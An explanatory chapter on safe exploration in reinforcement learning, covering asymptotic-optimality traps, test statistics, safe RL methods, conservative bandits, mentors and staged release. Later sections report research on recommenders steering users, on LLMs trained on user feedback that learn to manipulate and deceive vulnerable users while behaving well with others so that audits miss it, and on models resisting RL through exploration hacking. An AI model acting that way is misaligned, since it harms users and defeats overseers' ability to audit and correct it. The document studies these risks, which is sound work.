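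### Must a thorough explorer fall into a trap?

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that some guarantees of eventual success are dangerous in themselves. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position. The argument has three steps:

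1. **Such an agent never stops trying everything.** Suppose a lever has given nothing in 1,000 pulls. There is a possible world that has matched the real one so far, but in which the next pull brings maximum reward forever. An agent that had given up on the lever would fail in that world, so it can't give up for good. The same holds for any computable sequence of actions in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
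2. **Repeated danger adds up.** If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 100 pulls with a probability of 37% and 1,000 pulls with a probability of 0.004%.
3. **The agent is therefore destroyed or incapacitated.** With probability 1, it either meets its end or loses every recurring opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome *incapacitation*, because almost any capable agent in the real world has some means of destroying itself.

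The first step assumes that the agent isn't already on course to get near-maximum reward forever, because an agent that was would have no reason to explore further. The known asymptotically optimal agents, including one based on Thompson sampling, try everything even when this assumption is false.

The argument holds, but it puts no limit on how long the agent can survive. The agent has to return to each lever infinitely often, but it doesn't have to do so at any minimum rate. If it pulls the dangerous lever only at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on, it makes seven pulls in the first million steps and has a 93% chance of surviving all seven.

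Much also depends on the word "any". Designers can often rule out a paradise behind the lever, which removes the learner's reason to pull it. A surgical robot, for example, doesn't have to consider the possibility that cutting an artery brings endless reward. For a limited machine, incapacitation may even be what the engineer wants. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. The argument leaves room for safe learning, but not for a guarantee of both eventual optimality in every possible world and safety in a dangerous one.

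An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A doubtful action gives no reward until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to its never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the doubtful action immediately is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe one. But if the doubtful action fails at step 100, the agent raises that probability to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

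This is deliberately incomplete learning, and it carries a 1% chance of missing something good. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

### What a clean test record proves

Testing before release seems the obvious protection, but it says little about rare accidents. If each trial has an accident with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest accident rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

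$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without an accident, a tester can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 1%. A fleet that went on to make a million trips could still have nearly 10,000 accidents. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an accident, or about 47,000 with one. Even if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, 74% of 300-trial tests will have no accidents.

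These figures assume that the trials are independent, that test conditions match real use, and that the policy stays the same. A learner breaks the last assumption whenever it updates. Last week's 30,000 clean trips are evidence about this week's policy only if the update left its behaviour alone in the situations that matter. A system that keeps exploring therefore needs limits that hold even when its policy changes, and each kind of limit relies on an assumption:

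| Safeguard | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Simulator | What is dangerous in reality is also dangerous in the simulator |
| Known safe region | A small change in the action has a limited effect |
| Reward floor | Good rounds can make up for bad ones |
| Asking a human | The learner notices unfamiliar situations, and the human knows what to avoid |
| Staged release | Harm shows up quickly, among the people exposed first |

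### Simulators and safe regions

In a simulator, accidents cost nothing. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven methods of safe reinforcement learning on eight simulated tasks, such as steering around hazards or making a humanoid move forward under a low ceiling. Each task had three levels of difficulty and counted a cost as well as a reward. A policy passed as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table gives the results for four of the methods, and for an ordinary algorithm (PPO), after 500 million training steps:

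| Method | What it does about cost | Safe, out of 24 | Highest safe reward, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a penalty according to whether the cost is too high | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 20 | 6 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit | 17 | 8 |

PPOLag was the safest method but seldom earned much reward, while the method with the most wins broke the limit on 7 of the 24 tasks. With camera images instead of exact measurements, the methods earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit. These scores are for finished policies. A method that ends up safe can still break its limit during training, which matters when training happens outside a simulator.

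*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) aims for safety during learning too. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data and keeps it as a fallback. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then falling back. It takes the action only if the total is below the budget.

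Suppose the limit on total harm is 25, the harm so far is 12, and the estimate for the next action is 8. The total is 20, so the learner takes the action. Where the learner has little data, a penalty for uncertainty might raise the same estimate to 15. The total is then 27, which is over the limit, so the cautious policy takes over. More data shrink the penalty, which lets the learner explore more.

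SOOPER stayed within its safety limits throughout learning on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from what the cautious policy had trained on. Wendl and colleagues also ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER met its safety limit throughout and ended up earning about twice the reward of its starting policy.

That is unusually good evidence for learning on real hardware, but the guarantee has demanding conditions. The fallback must be safe in every world consistent with prior knowledge, the uncertainty estimates must be reliable, and someone must reset the system between episodes. The limit also applies only to expected cost, so a single run can far exceed it. If 99 runs have zero cost and one has a cost of 2,400, the average is 24, which is within the budget.

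A learner can also work outwards from behaviour that it knows to be safe. Suppose a robot arm presses with a force of 20 newtons at a speed of 1 metre per second, and the limit is 50 newtons. If the force rises by at most 30 newtons for each extra metre per second, every speed up to 2 is safe. If the arm then tries 2 and measures 35 newtons, it can go up to 2.5. But if the arm starts to vibrate at 2.3 and the force jumps, the proof of safety was invalid because it assumed the wrong maximum rate. The learner also can't get past a dangerous range of speeds, so if 3 to 4 is dangerous and 5 is excellent, it will never find out about 5.

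### A floor under the reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to lose more than a fixed share of its revenue at any point. If its present page earns $\mu_0$ per round and it can give up a fraction $\alpha$, its budget after $t$ rounds is

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t$$

where $\mu_{a_s}$ is the average reward of the page it showed in round $s$. The budget must never fall below zero.

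To keep 95% of the baseline's reward, the company sets $\alpha = 0.05$. Each round with the present page adds $0.05\mu_0$ to the budget, and an experiment that earns nothing removes $0.95\mu_0$. Offsetting one such experiment takes 19 rounds with the present page, so the company can experiment in one round out of 20. If it knows that even a bad page earns at least half as much as the present one, an experiment removes at most $0.45\mu_0$, and the company can experiment in one round out of 10.

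Wu and colleagues' algorithm finds the page that an upper-confidence-bound rule would choose, then works out the budget from cautious estimates. It shows that page only if the budget would stay above zero, and otherwise shows the present page. New pages that perform well add to the budget, so the restriction loosens over time. This gradual approach adds a fixed amount to the worst-case regret, whereas a simpler plan that saves up the whole budget before exploring multiplies it. Wu and colleagues prove that some added regret is unavoidable.

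Rounds that follow the baseline policy are safe but not very informative. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that data from this policy may support good estimates only for a limited range of actions. In tasks with many steps, returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the exploration budget at once, according to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For example, a robot that has wandered into a corner has to get out before the baseline policy earns its usual reward.

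A floor on the running total protects the company better than it protects the people it serves. If each round is a different patient, giving 19 patients the usual treatment doesn't help a twentieth whose treatment did nothing. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the floor to every round separately. This would protect each patient, but with $\alpha = 0.05$ it rules out any treatment that might be more than 5% worse than the usual one.

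### Asking someone who knows

Letting a learner ask a human for help doesn't automatically make exploration safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, a learner with access to a mentor either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, both the learner's shortfall and its rate of asking can fall towards zero.

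The 2025 paper that describes "Heaven or Hell" extends this result to learners that also have to earn reward, in worlds where the same situation never occurs twice. The learner asks the mentor for help when a situation is too unlike those it already knows. Its average shortfall relative to the mentor shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Cutting that bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps if $n = 1$ and $10^{22}$ times as many if $n = 10$. The theorem shows that safe learning of this kind is possible, but it doesn't predict how long a real robot would need.

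Cohen and colleagues tested an agent called Mentee, which hands a decision to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. The world was a grid of 100 squares, about a fifth of which held traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee left about 7% of its moves to the mentor and earned more than the mentor did. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

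The test was easy because the mentor had perfect knowledge of the only danger. Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken predictions, since the mentor makes only its exploration safe. Mentoring can also take a lot of human time. A system that makes 10,000 decisions an hour and refers 7% of them to a person needs 700 answers an hour.

### Staged release and who bears the cost

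Staged release exposes a few people to a change before everyone else. Suppose a change seriously harms 1 person in 10,000. Releasing it to a million people at once would harm about 100. A first stage of 1,000 people would have a 90% chance of harming no one, and so would probably not reveal the problem. A stage of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of revealing it and would harm about 3 people on average. But the harm has to appear before the next stage begins, and a borrower can take months to default on a loan. Staged release also doesn't help when even one accident is unacceptable.

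Those 3 people would bear the burden of protecting the rest. In most exploration, too, the people in the experiment take the risk, while later people get most of the benefit. Sometimes the experiment gives participants an opportunity, as it would have for the extra applicants that the exploring hiring model selected for interview. Sometimes the experimenter and the participant both lose, as when one of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers defaulted.

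Exploration can also affect some groups more than others. If learning what works for a group takes 500 trials, each on a different person, the trials involve 5% of a group of 10,000 but half of a group of 1,000. The smaller group needs the knowledge just as much, but each member is ten times as likely to be in the experiment. Exploration is easiest to justify when the people at risk belong to the group that will benefit, know about the experiment, and can refuse without losing the ordinary service. Most websites that vary what they show do so without asking users, which is easier to defend for the order of videos than for credit or medical advice.

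### Learners that change their users

A learner can also do harm if it gets better at its task by steering its users instead of learning about them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in its inputs. They asked when a learner that gains from such a change will start to pursue it. The patrol and click loops described earlier can arise even when the learner gains nothing from the change.

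In one simple test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the honest prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, the total squared error of honest predictions averages 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number every time raises its average error from 1 to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25.

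Learners almost never learned this trick under ordinary training, which lowers the error of the current round. They often failed the test under *population-based training* with large populations, although the measure of success was the same. This method runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to steer had lower errors later, so they tended to survive. A company may create a similar pressure if it compares several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the most engagement after a month.

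In another test, an agent could cooperate, which reduced its immediate reward by half a point and added a full point to its next reward. An agent trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, but many agents did under population-based training. A simple learner trained without population-based training also cooperated in 3 runs out of 5. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting, which made cooperating look better. A designer therefore can't assume that a learner trained only on immediate reward will ignore later rewards.

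Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. Seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and types of reader who disliked the top article visited less often. With population-based training, predictions improved sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. When recommenders with accuracy above 60% were compared at the same accuracy, those trained this way had changed their readers more. This shows that changing the training method can strengthen the effect even when the goal stays the same. Because the simulation assumes that articles change people, it can't show how much real news services change their readers.

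The time over which a system adds up its rewards, called its horizon, also matters. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who would rate conspiracy content at −100 now but at +100 once he believed it. Over three steps, showing it to him adds up to +100, so a system that plans that far ahead turns him into a believer. Planning only one step ahead would prevent this but encourage clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust later. No choice of horizon removes every incentive of this kind.

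Chatbots can learn to manipulate too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An auditor who read 20 random conversations with such a model would have a 67% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns, based on incentives rather than measurements, that personalised models might also gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically useful directions.

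A language model can also influence its training by not trying some actions. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models can learn to resist reinforcement learning by changing how they explore.

### Remedies and their objections

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from any steering. This brought steering close to its ordinary level in most versions of the two small tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

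Another approach is to change what the system maximises. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possibilities and found a serious objection to each:

| What the system maximises | Objection |
|---|---|
| The person's approval at each moment | It pays to change what the person approves of |
| The person's approval at the end | Manipulation succeeds if the person ends up approving |
| Approval by the person's original standards | The person may be held to views they would have outgrown |
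| Approval by the standards the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person improve on them, and may still exert unwanted influence |
| Approval at each moment, with the person's preferences kept on their natural course | There may be little the system is allowed to do |
| Approval of the next action alone | Clickbait still pays, and the system becomes less capable |
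| Approval by one set of standards chosen as correct | Someone has to choose them |
| A result that every possible version of the person prefers to having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Even the original standards can lead a system to change someone. In one example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, so a system that serves this ambition pushes him towards it. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the system keeps pushing him to be one.

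In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose training a model of users on past records to predict how a new recommender would shift their preferences. They then penalise departures from "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have occurred without the service. The method estimated preference shifts well in simulation.

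*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that such remedies depend on knowing which preferences people want to have. It adds that after repeated retraining, it is hard to tell whether a system has learned about its users, whether they changed by themselves, or whether the system led them to behave in ways that suit it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for data that shift partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons, and works out when repeated retraining can keep up.

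In a live service, a randomised holdout can separate the system's influence from outside causes. Suppose that during a World Cup, interest in football rises by 12 percentage points among people who get recommendations and by 9 points in a randomly chosen holdout group that doesn't get them. The recommendations then account for about 3 points, provided they don't also affect the holdout group. The operators still have to decide whether those 3 points help or harm users.
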